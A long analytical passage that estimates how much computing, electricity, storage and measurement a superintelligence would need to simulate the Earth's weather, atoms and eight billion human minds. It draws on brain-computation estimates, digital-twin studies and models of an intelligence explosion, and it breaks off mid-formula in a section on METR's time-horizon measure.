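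As in a reanalysis, a physics model fills the gaps between measurements, but it doesn't add fine detail. ECMWF's estimates of the current weather, for example, contain no individual thunderclouds. To study errors in thunderstorms, Selz and Craig first had to run ICON for a simulated day to let the clouds form. A kilometre-scale model that starts from such data may predict a large storm system correctly, but most of the small clouds inside it will be plausible without matching the real ones.

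Measuring every cloud with one sensor for each cubic kilometre of the lowest ten kilometres of air would take about five billion sensors. They would probably improve forecasts of local storms over the next few hours, but measuring small eddies would add little to a forecast for next week.

Measuring large weather patterns more accurately may do more to improve forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that such errors may often limit forecasts even of fairly small weather systems. Wider satellite coverage has already improved forecasts. Zhang and colleagues report larger gains in the Southern Hemisphere, which has few ground stations but now dense satellite coverage.

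A superintelligence could help by designing better instruments and extracting more from existing measurements. Zhang and colleagues' estimate implies that cutting today's errors tenfold would extend forecasts by up to five days, more than the gain of the previous thirty years. A second tenfold cut would add much less.

Measuring the Earth atom by atom is hopeless, because nearly all of its atoms lie deeper than anyone has drilled. The deepest hole reaches about 12 kilometres, and the centre is 6,370 kilometres down.

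A predictive simulation of people would also be limited by weather forecasting. Even if it modelled a commuter's mind perfectly, it couldn't predict a month ahead whether rain would keep her at home on a particular morning.

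## Simulating eight billion people

The gap looks much smaller for simulating minds than for simulating atoms. Simulating every atom of the Earth in real time on ordinary chips would take the power output of billions of billions of Suns. But if one careful estimate of how much computing a brain does is about right, simulating everyone's thinking might take only a few hundred times the combined computing power of today's AI chips.

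### All of human mental history

Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to simulate the mental life of everyone who has ever lived. He assumed 100 billion people, an average life of 50 years, and between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second for each brain:

10^11 people × 50 years × 3 × 10^7 seconds a year = 1.5 × 10^20 seconds

1.5 × 10^20 seconds × 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second = 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations

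His paper gives the total as 10^33 to 10^36, about a fifteenth of what his own inputs produce. The error doesn't affect his argument, because he compares the total with a computer as massive as a large planet. He puts that computer at 10^42 operations a second, so it could complete even the corrected upper figure in fifteen millionths of a second. Fifty years is probably also too long for an average lifespan, since for most of history a large share of children died young, but that changes the total by a factor of only two or three.

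The figures for the brain matter far more, because they differ by a factor of a thousand. The lower one comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who took the computing needed to copy how a small piece of nervous tissue in the retina sharpens contrast and scaled it up to the whole brain. The upper one comes from counting the signals that neurons, the brain's signaling cells, pass to each other at junctions called synapses. With roughly 100 billion neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron and 100 signals a second at each synapse, the brain handles 5 × 10^16 signals a second.

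### How much computing a brain needs

A hundred signals a second is much too high for an average neuron. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and gave a wider range. His main method also counts signals, but assumes that a typical neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, this gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

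Another of his methods sets an upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules or so (the Landauer limit), so a brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that. Carlsmith finds this argument persuasive, though not conclusive. He concludes that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and he puts the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent.

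He has in mind the tasks a brain can do, such as writing software or reviewing a scientific paper. A program could match a person at all of them while working in a completely different way. A simulation that has to reproduce the brain's own workings may need much more detail, and the amount of computing rises very quickly as detail is added. The table assumes 1,000 operations per update of each item, with 10,000 updates a second for voltages and chemicals and 10^15 for molecules.

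| What the simulation tracks in each brain | Operations a second per brain | For 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever is enough to match its abilities | 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 |
| The voltage in 10^15 small pieces of neuron | 10^22 | 8 × 10^31 |
| 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 smaller pieces | 10^25 | 8 × 10^34 |
| All 10^25 or so molecules | 10^43 | 8 × 10^52 |

Old video games show the same effect on a small scale. *Simulation Inferences*, an essay on Bostrom's argument, points out that an early program for playing Nintendo games on a PC needed only a 25 MHz processor, though it was somewhat inaccurate and the games had to be changed to run on it. A much more accurate program needs 1,600 MHz. A simulation of every transistor in the 1972 game Pong, which has just two bats and a ball, runs at fewer than ten frames a second on a 3,000 MHz processor.

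Nobody knows which row of the table a simulated person would need. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call this a central, unresolved question and list hormones, glial cells and signalling peptides among the things that could matter. They expect the bottom row to stay out of reach, because simulations of individual molecules usually cover billionths of a second and they think it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for long enough to be useful. If Carlsmith's upper limit is right, the lower three rows describe mostly chemistry that keeps the brain alive, and a good coarse model could leave most of it out.

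No one has yet properly tested Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations a second. The closest test so far is a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, which Lu and colleagues ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. If each chip could do 10^13 operations a second, running the network in real time would have taken chips with a combined capacity of about 10^19, ten thousand times Carlsmith's figure. Much of that capacity is probably wasted, because memory and the connections between chips are the main bottlenecks in simulations of this size, so the processors are often idle. A superintelligence might remove most of the waste, but the only working example so far is at the high end of the range.

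### Eight billion at once

Simulating eight billion people at 10^15 operations a second each would take 8 × 10^24 operations a second, well beyond what the world's AI chips can do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that about 16 million were running. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that AI uses, so the running chips could do about 1.6 × 10^22. Simulating everyone would have taken 500 times as many chips. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would cut the shortfall to a factor of about 170 by now.

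On this estimate, one H100 matches one brain, so the chips running at the end of 2025 could have supported about 16 million AIs that each used as much computing as a person. A superintelligence might need much more computing than one person, or a bit less, but it wouldn't need eight billion brains' worth to outthink any human. For simulating minds alone, the gap is roughly the ratio of the number of people to the number of human-sized minds the chips can run.

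With Carlsmith's lowest figure, 10^13, the shortfall at the end of 2025 was only a factor of five, and it may have nearly disappeared since. With 10^17, it was a factor of 50,000. If the voltage in every small piece of a neuron matters, it was a factor of about five billion.

Electricity would be a serious problem too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centres for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts each. For eight billion people:

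8 × 10^9 × 1.1 kilowatts ≈ 9 × 10^12 watts

The world generates about 3.5 × 10^12 watts of electricity on average, so the simulation would use two and a half times that supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that more than 15 million H100-equivalents draw over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each, before server and data centre overheads. Even at that rate, the chips alone would need one and a half times the world's electricity.

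This reflects the limits of today's chips more than the demands of simulating minds. Eight billion real brains run on about 160 gigawatts, equivalent to less than 5 percent of the world's electricity supply, and physics allows computers to be far more efficient than brains. If the simulation didn't have to predict anything, the chips of 2025 could in principle have run one simulated day every 500 days.

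Running a simulation more slowly doesn't reduce the memory it needs, though. Bostrom thought memory would be no harder to supply than processing power, but this now looks doubtful for simulations that follow each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a human brain would need one or two million gigabytes, more than 16,000 H100s can hold in their own memory. Eight billion brains would need at least 10^25 bytes, over 600 times the world's total digital storage in 2025, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 16 zettabytes (1.6 × 10^22 bytes).

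A simulation might need far less storage if it only had to record what makes each person different. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (no relation to the Landauer limit) used memory tests to estimate that people learn about two bits a second. *Simulation Inferences* notes that this adds up to only hundreds of megabytes over a lifetime. At 300 megabytes each, files for all eight billion people would take up 2.4 exabytes, and the biggest data centres can already store several exabytes. One shared model of how people work could then simulate everyone, using a separate file for each person. Today's AI services already work a bit like this, with a single model serving millions of users. But Landauer's tests measured what people could recall or recognise, so they may have missed traits such as a person's temper or way of walking.

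### Detail only where someone looks

These estimates cover only the people, not the world they live in. Bostrom expects that world to add little, since the simulators he imagines fill in fine detail only where someone looks. In his 2025 FAQ, he compares this with computer games, which usually draw only what the player can see and may create new places as the player reaches them. He expects a superintelligence to take such tricks much further. Since the simulated brains are part of the program, it could even detect that someone was about to turn their head and prepare the view.

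Bostrom may underestimate the computation needed to simulate what people sense. He points out that people take in at most about 10^8 bits a second, which is tiny compared with the computation needed to simulate a brain, but generating that input takes much more work than storing it. Convincing input for all the senses might take a few times 10^14 operations a second per person, which is more than Bostrom's lower estimate for a brain. Shared surroundings reduce the work. In a full stadium, the computer has to simulate the match only once and then render it from 50,000 seats. Even so, the surroundings could plausibly increase the total by half, though this hardly matters when the brain estimates differ by factors of a thousand.

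Computers are the big exception, as Bostrom says. Someone may check the answer to a long calculation, so even a simulation that only has to be convincing may have to run every computer in full. At the end of 2025, simulating the world's AI chips would have added only 1/500 to the computing needed for eight billion minds. If the stock of chips kept tripling every year, simulating them would take as much computing as simulating the minds in less than six years. Bostrom says in a footnote that machines might eventually take more computing to simulate than nervous systems.

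Inventing details only when someone looks at them mostly works for a convincing simulation. If a doctor looks at a tissue sample under a microscope, the computer can invent the cells on the spot, because nobody has seen them before. It can make them healthy or cancerous, and the doctor will find either believable.

A predictive simulation can't wait until somebody looks before filling in the details, because a real patient either has cancer or doesn't. If she does, the tumour has been growing unseen for years, and it will determine whether she is alive in 2030. The same goes for a crack inside an aircraft wing or a new virus in a cave full of bats. Much of what will surprise people next year is already happening out of sight, so a simulation that models it only when somebody looks will start too late and have to guess what they find.

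A plausible simulation falls in between. Tumours, cracks and viruses need to turn up in it about as often as they do in reality, but they don't have to match the actual ones. Statistics may be enough for that, and they take very little computing.

### Copying a particular person

The same difference applies to people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* splits copying a brain into two largely separate problems: learning how brains work in general, and scanning the particular brain, which the essay compares to reading out the weights of an artificial neural network. Scientists need to learn how brains work only once, but they have to scan each person's brain separately. A superintelligence can't replace those scans with reasoning, because the information is inside people's heads.

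Today's methods are nowhere near good enough. To see the synapses, researchers have to remove the brain after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that imaging one human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 of these microscopes at current speeds. The largest piece of human brain imaged so far is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Software found around 16,000 cells in it, but the first release included only 104 that people had fully checked, which took more than three and a half hours per cell. AI is making the checking much faster. Storing the images is also a problem. At two bytes per point, one brain takes 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, so without compression the images of eight brains would fill all the world's digital storage.

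A perfect wiring diagram wouldn't be enough either, because it shows which neurons connect but much less about how strongly they connect or what they were doing at the time. Zanichelli and colleagues consider recording every neuron in a living human brain "permanently out of reach", because methods that cover the whole brain blur neurons together and methods that pick out single neurons reach very few of them. "Permanently" may be too strong, since a superintelligence might design better instruments. But it would still have to get sensors next to billions of cells in billions of people, and it would presumably need their permission.

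Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons since 1986, and any laptop has enough computing power to simulate them. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, almost forty years after the diagram, models had made real progress and could reproduce particular behaviours.

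### Predicting people from what they say and do

Learning from people's behaviour takes less computation than simulating their brains. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. The diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it.

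Before language models worked well, researchers tested how accurately ordinary records could predict people's lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for American children. They had almost 13,000 pieces of information on each of about 4,200 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers gave them the outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families and asked them to predict those for the other half. The outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family was short of money and whether it had been evicted.

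The predictions were poor. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, the best models reduced the squared error by only about 20 percent for grades and money troubles, and by about 5 percent for the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four inputs did nearly as well. But the teams' models were trained on only a few thousand families and had no other information about human life.

Language models start with a lot of general knowledge about people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford used this to build simulated versions of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each person for two hours about their life and views. To simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model the full transcript and told it to answer as that person would. They then compared how the model and the person answered the same long social survey.

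The simulated people's answers matched the real people's about 69 percent of the time. When the real people took the same survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81 percent of the time, so the simulations were about 85 percent as good at predicting people's answers as the people themselves. That figure fell to about 71 percent when the model was given only age, sex, race and politics. The interview therefore helped, but most of the score came from those four facts. The simulations did less well in games where people had to decide whether to share money or trust a stranger.

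A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, George Gui and colleagues at Columbia made digital twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions, then ran nineteen new studies on both the twins and the people. The twins were 75 percent accurate, but so were generic characters based only on demographics. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was about 0.2, which means the twins accounted for about 4 percent of the differences between people. Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because most people give fairly ordinary answers, so a twin that always gives an ordinary answer will usually be close but will miss whatever is unusual about the person.

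Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and would probably do better, though how much better depends on what the answers leave out. Two hours of conversation is about 6,500 words, or 40 kilobytes of text, perhaps a ten-thousandth of what Landauer thought a person learns in a lifetime. Phones, emails and bank records hold far more. A superintelligence with access to all of them would have detailed information about some people, but much less about a farmer who pays in cash and doesn't own a phone.

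### Whole societies

Groups are easier to predict than individuals. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans, such as how much a message would change people's opinions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real average effects. It did just as well on experiments that were still unpublished when OpenAI trained the model, so its accuracy can't just be due to memorized results. But predicting the average effect on a group doesn't show which people will change their minds.

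Researchers have also simulated large numbers of people interacting with one another. In 2025 Jinghua Piao and colleagues at Tsinghua University built AgentSociety, in which more than 10,000 language-model characters work, travel, spend money and talk, with about five million interactions. They used it to study political polarisation, a basic income and the effects of a hurricane. An earlier system, OASIS, put up to a million characters on a simulated social network, one for every 8,000 people on Earth. Its characters were more likely than real people to follow the crowd.

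It is hard to say how much to trust these simulated societies. They reproduce some patterns that sociologists already knew about, but the language models were trained on text that describes those patterns. When Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed the field in 2025, they found that many studies judged their simulations only by whether they seemed believable. That is a very weak test of whether a simulation can predict what a real society will do. A proper test would have a simulated society forecast something that hasn't happened yet, then compare the forecast with what happens.

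### Small errors in the brain

Even if a superintelligence had a perfect scan of everyone, down to some fine level of detail, the copies would drift away from the originals, because brains seem to amplify small disturbances much as weather does. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues made single neurons in living rats' brains fire one extra time. Each extra signal led to about 28 more in the next neurons in line. If each of those had the same effect, and so on, the third round would add about 22,000. Noise sets off extra signals all the time, so nobody could predict for long exactly when each neuron will fire.

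This may matter less than it sounds. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex must rely mainly on how often neurons fire, because the exact timing of the firing is so noisy. People also stay recognisably themselves from one day to the next. As with Heninger and Johnson's pinball, the statistics can stay steady while the details vary. A good copy of a shy person would probably still be shy after a year, but it would have had different conversations from the original and made some close decisions differently.

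Those differences add up faster in a population than in one person. Which sperm reaches an egg depends on tiny details of timing, so a delay of a few seconds can produce a different child. Even if the simulation began with perfect copies of all eight billion people, nearly all the babies born after about nine months would be different from the real ones. There would be about as many of them, and they would grow up and go to school at realistic rates. With a few hundred times today's chips, and a good deal of luck about how brains work, a superintelligence might be able to run a world like that, but no number of chips would let it simulate the people who will actually be born.

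## How long the gap would take to close

The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If it keeps tripling every year, in less than five years it will reach the few hundred times today's size needed to simulate everyone's thinking, as long as a brain needs only 10^15 operations a second.

The earlier formula, T = G / r, works for any gap. If computing power multiplies by g every year, r is log₁₀ g, so the gap closes in

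T = G / log₁₀ g

years. Tripling adds about 0.48 orders a year, growing tenfold adds one, and growing a hundredfold adds two.

### At a steady rate

Today's AI chips can together do roughly 5 × 10^22 operations a second. Simulating eight billion minds in real time takes 8 × 10^24 operations a second, using the figure above of 10^15 per mind. Simulating every atom in the Earth in real time takes about 10^68, if the computer updates each atom every femtosecond and needs 1,000 operations per update.

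| Level of detail | Gap today, in orders of magnitude | Growth of 3 times a year | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometre-wide cells of air and sea | None | Already closed | Already closed | Already closed |
| Individual minds | 2.2 | 4.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| Atoms | 45 | 95 years | 45 years | 23 years |

There is no gap at the kilometre level because ICON already simulates the air and sea much faster than real time. The gap for minds could be 9.2 orders of magnitude rather than 2.2 if a simulation has to track the voltage in every small piece of a neuron. Closing it would then take 19 years at the slowest of these rates and a little under five at the fastest. Uncertainty about how much detail a brain simulation needs therefore changes the wait about as much as the difference between tripling and growing a hundredfold each year.

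Growth of three times a year is closest to the current rate for hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, estimates that computing power for running AI models grows very roughly 2.5 times a year. The computing used in the biggest training runs has grown 4.5 times a year. Forethought gets growth of over ten times a year only by including better training algorithms, which wouldn't speed up a simulation of air or atoms. All the times in the table also assume that the target stays fixed.

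### When every doubling comes sooner

Growth might not stay steady. Suppose that computing power takes six months to double, and that each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 5 × (1 − 0.9^n) years

The total time stays below five years however large n becomes, so on paper unlimited doublings fit into five years. Simulating everyone's thinking takes 7.4 doublings, or 2.7 years. Simulating the voltages as well takes about 31 doublings in total, or 4.8 years. Simulating atoms takes about 150 doublings, which the computer would reach around twenty seconds before the five years ended, with computing power then doubling every two seconds.

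No factory can double the world's chips in two seconds, and electricity would run short long before doublings had to be that fast. At 1.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, today's AI chips draw about 50 gigawatts. If chips didn't become more efficient, they would use all the electricity the world now generates after six doublings, or 2.3 years, and would need all the sunlight that falls on the Earth after 22 doublings, or four and a half years. More efficient chips would postpone these limits, but at the atom level even irreversible chips that were as efficient as possible would need the power of billions of billions of Suns. The atom row of the table is therefore only arithmetic unless somebody builds an almost perfectly reversible computer.

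The time each round of improvement takes also limits how fast the gap could close. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells a story from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in which AIs do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling in speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so progress becomes infinite after four years. But somebody has to design, build and start using each system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*, and proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

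If each round takes at least a month, at most sixty fit into five years, and sixty finite improvements make a finite total, however large each one is. In the example above, the doubling time shrinks to a month after about four years. If it then stays at a month, reaching the atom level takes another eleven years instead of another ten months.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get anywhere near zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each generation might bring a bigger gain than the last. But *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that bigger gains don't automatically shorten generation times. Checking each new system may take longer as the systems get more complicated.

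### Three feedback loops

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. Those machines could design still better ones, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

Good didn't say which part of the machine would improve. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought describe three separate feedback loops:

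- **Software.** AIs find better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AIs on the same chips.
- **Chip technology.** AIs design chips that do more work for the same money or electricity. Existing factories have to make the new designs, and an advanced chip spends about three months in the factory.
- **Chip production.** AIs and robots build more chip factories, along with the power plants and machinery that the factories need.

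The three loops together could raise effective computing power by an estimated 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before physical limits stop them. That figure includes software gains that only reduce the computing power AI needs. Even if all 30 orders of magnitude helped with simulating atoms, they would not close a gap of 45.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude, because by some measures language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood. Forethought expects the limit for software to be far beyond the human brain. Chip production could grow at least as much. Going from 50 gigawatts to all the sunlight that falls on the Earth would be an increase of 6.5 orders of magnitude, and using the Sun's whole output would add more than nine. The limits of chip technology are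 disputed.

The software loop could start first, since a new AI can go to work as soon as its training ends. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, model what happens once AIs do all the research. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research effort, then

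dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. λ measures how much extra researchers help, given that some of them duplicate each other's work. When AIs do all the research, research effort E grows in proportion to the software level A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

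Chan and colleagues took their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who had estimated both exponents from the history of three fields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate takes about five weeks.

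Taken literally, this series becomes infinite after 19 months, which Chan and colleagues don't believe would happen. They also stress how uncertain the exponents are. Progress accelerates only if the ratio λ/β is above 1, but in two of the three fields its 90 percent interval extends well below 1. In 2025 Forethought estimated a roughly even chance of a self-accelerating software loop, which still seems reasonable.

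### Whether the research would stall

AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A million brilliant researchers who share one computer may spend most of their time waiting for it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this objection with a formula that economists use for factories:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power, L is research labour, and ρ measures how well K and L can replace each other. When ρ is negative and K stays fixed, even infinite labour can't raise Y above 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's pace. That limit is about six times today's pace if ρ is −0.4, a value Epoch AI took from a study of American manufacturing. It is 32 times if ρ is −0.2, and about a thousand times if ρ is −0.1.

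Forethought doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. The studies behind them covered cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measured the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. AI researchers can also often learn a lot from small models, while washing-machine manufacturers can't learn much by making tiny washing machines.

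The main disagreement is about how big the experiments have to be. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of ability. But this doesn't help if the only useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because better algorithms also make the biggest models more capable, and the experiments have to match them. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips over the past ten years, so the number of such large experiments has fallen, yet progress hasn't slowed.

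In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether labour can replace computing power. They found that it can in their basic model, but not when they account for the growing size of the largest models, so the question remains open. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could add five orders of magnitude of effective training compute in under a year.

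Computing power also affects the estimates of diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill's historical data come from years when researchers and chips both multiplied, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from chips. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allowing for this cuts the estimated returns to research about threefold, to below 1, which would mean that progress fades instead of accelerating. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to test this, such as giving research teams random amounts of computing power.

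A few tasks that AIs can't do could also limit the speed of research. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the work, and the rest can't go ahead without it. Even if AIs did their nine tenths instantly, research would be only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes making AIs more efficient, which speeds up the nine tenths but soon stops helping, from making them more capable, which lets them take over some of the remaining tenth and so raises the limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes shortages of human labour, data and several kinds of computing among the possible bottlenecks, so removing one may only expose the next.

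In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AIs may automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly make them good at everything else. He thinks AIs get good at what they practise, and that for most jobs the practice data don't exist. The internet has plenty of advice about running a company, but hardly any step-by-step records of somebody doing it. Programming is an exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. Reed also doubts that AIs can simulate the missing practice. Nobody knows what customers want until the customers choose, so a company's AI can't work it out inside a data centre.

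This would delay superintelligence, which by definition has to be good at nearly everything, and it would make people harder to simulate for the same reason.

In an essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought replies that Reed's argument fits trained AIs better than the methods used to train them. An AI trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero training method worked for both games. Human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah, yet they learned string theory. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore design a method that learns new jobs from very little experience, then collect that experience. If a thousand people in one job wore cameras for four months, an AI would have over 300 years of practice to learn from.

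I find this mostly persuasive about jobs that many people do in similar ways.

 It works less well for running a country, since there are few presidents to film and each has only a few years in office.

Steven Byrnes thinks superintelligence may not need any of this. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a more brain-like kind of AI will reach superintelligence and that language models never will. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a mind at human level and human speed. He also thinks that once the new method showed promise, superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of further research. His evidence is the brain, which runs on little power and grows from a fairly small genome. Nobody has found such a method, so his numbers are guesses. But if he is right, a superintelligence could appear on one person's computer, while simulating everyone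 on Earth would still take about eight billion graphics cards, one for each person.

### How much better chips could get

More efficient chips would narrow the gap without more power plants. If an H100 matches a brain, the brain does the same work on 20 watts instead of 1.1 kilowatts, or 55 times less power. People disagree about whether a machine could be much more efficient than the brain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, thinks it could. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. He pointed out that neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of their length before they can fire again.

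Jacob Cannell disagreed in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong which argues that the brain is already close to the practical limits. The Landauer limit applies to erasing a bit slowly, with no margin for error, and a switch that has to be fast and reliable needs roughly fifty times as much energy. A synapse also does more than flip one bit. Cannell compares its work to multiplying two small numbers, which takes a digital circuit thousands of switches. If the multiplication takes 10,000 switching steps, each at fifty times the limit, the total is half a million times the limit for one bit. Yudkowsky and Cannell could therefore agree about how much energy the brain uses and still disagree about how much useful work it does.

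Cannell adds that the brain spends much of its energy moving signals around, and that ordinary wires can't do this using much less energy. This limit is less firmly grounded in physics, because optical fibres carry signals over long distances with far less energy than his model of a wire allows. But optical parts are much bulkier than synapses. His limits also apply only to a machine that does the brain's calculations in roughly the brain's way, so they don't rule out reversible computing or a better algorithm that needs fewer calculations.

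The dispute hardly matters for the least demanding simulation of minds. Even if chips only matched the brain's energy efficiency, eight billion minds would run on 160 gigawatts. But the dispute matters a great deal if the simulation has to track voltages. On today's chips, that would take about 500 times as much power as all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. With chips 55 times more efficient, it would still take nine times the sunlight. If chips could then become another half a million times more efficient, and those gains applied to this kind of simulation, it would take slightly less power than the world's current electricity generation.

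### Software first, factories later

Better software could narrow the gap most at the level of minds. If a superintelligence discovered that 10^15 operations a second capture everything important about a brain, nobody would need to simulate the voltages. That would reduce the computation needed by seven orders of magnitude, as much as nearly fifteen years of tripling the number of chips every year would contribute. Better software could also make use of idle processors and let old climate models run on faster chips. It wouldn't reduce the number of atoms or remove the need for instruments to take measurements.

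In 2025, Forethought forecast that algorithms would become a thousand times more efficient over the next decade without a software feedback loop, and a billion times more efficient with one. But it forecast that the computing power for running AI would grow 10,000-fold in both cases. That would be enough to simulate eight billion minds at 10^15 operations a second each, but far too little to simulate the voltages in their brains.

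Hardware takes longer because people have to build it. A new factory for advanced chips usually takes two to four years, and it depends on machines that only a few companies can make. Power may take even longer. The world installed about 600 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, but night and clouds cut their average output to perhaps 90 gigawatts. Running eight billion minds on today's chips would require about 9,000 gigawatts, which would take a century of installing panels at that pace. Chips ten times as efficient would cut this to a decade.

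A superintelligence could exceed today's pace. Forethought describes an *industrial explosion*, in which robots build factories that build more robots. It compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, but the robots were improving quickly. Solar panels had also become more than 200 times cheaper since 1976. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, shows that physics allows fast construction, since it can double its mass in a few days using sunlight, water, air and a few minerals. But people would have to help build the first capable robots, so this growth would probably start slowly.

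Measurements would be slower still. The worldwide network of ocean floats took about seven years to grow to its first 3,000. Scanning everyone's brain would take far longer with today's microscopes. Better instruments could help enormously, but they can't speed up some measurements, such as tracking how the deep ocean changes over ten years.

The chips to run a superintelligence may already exist, so building one doesn't have to wait for any of this. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run about 20 million expert AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if they need no more computing power than today's AIs. That would be thousands of times as many researchers as the leading AI companies employ, but only one for every 400 people on Earth.

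Suppose the software explosion happens as fast as in their example and produces a superintelligence after 17 months. If the number of chips has kept tripling every year, the world would still need about 35 times as many to simulate everyone's thinking in real time. At the same rate, closing that gap would take another three years and three months. If the superintelligence raised hardware growth to tenfold a year, it would take about a year and a half. The superintelligence could then run a plausible simulation of eight billion people, but a predictive one would also have to wait for the brain scans.

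## How fast AI has progressed, and how forecasters have done

In late 2026, researchers published several new measurements of how fast AI systems' capabilities are improving. But simulating the planet also requires chips, electricity and instruments, which have grown at quite different speeds.

### Longer and longer tasks

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

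p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

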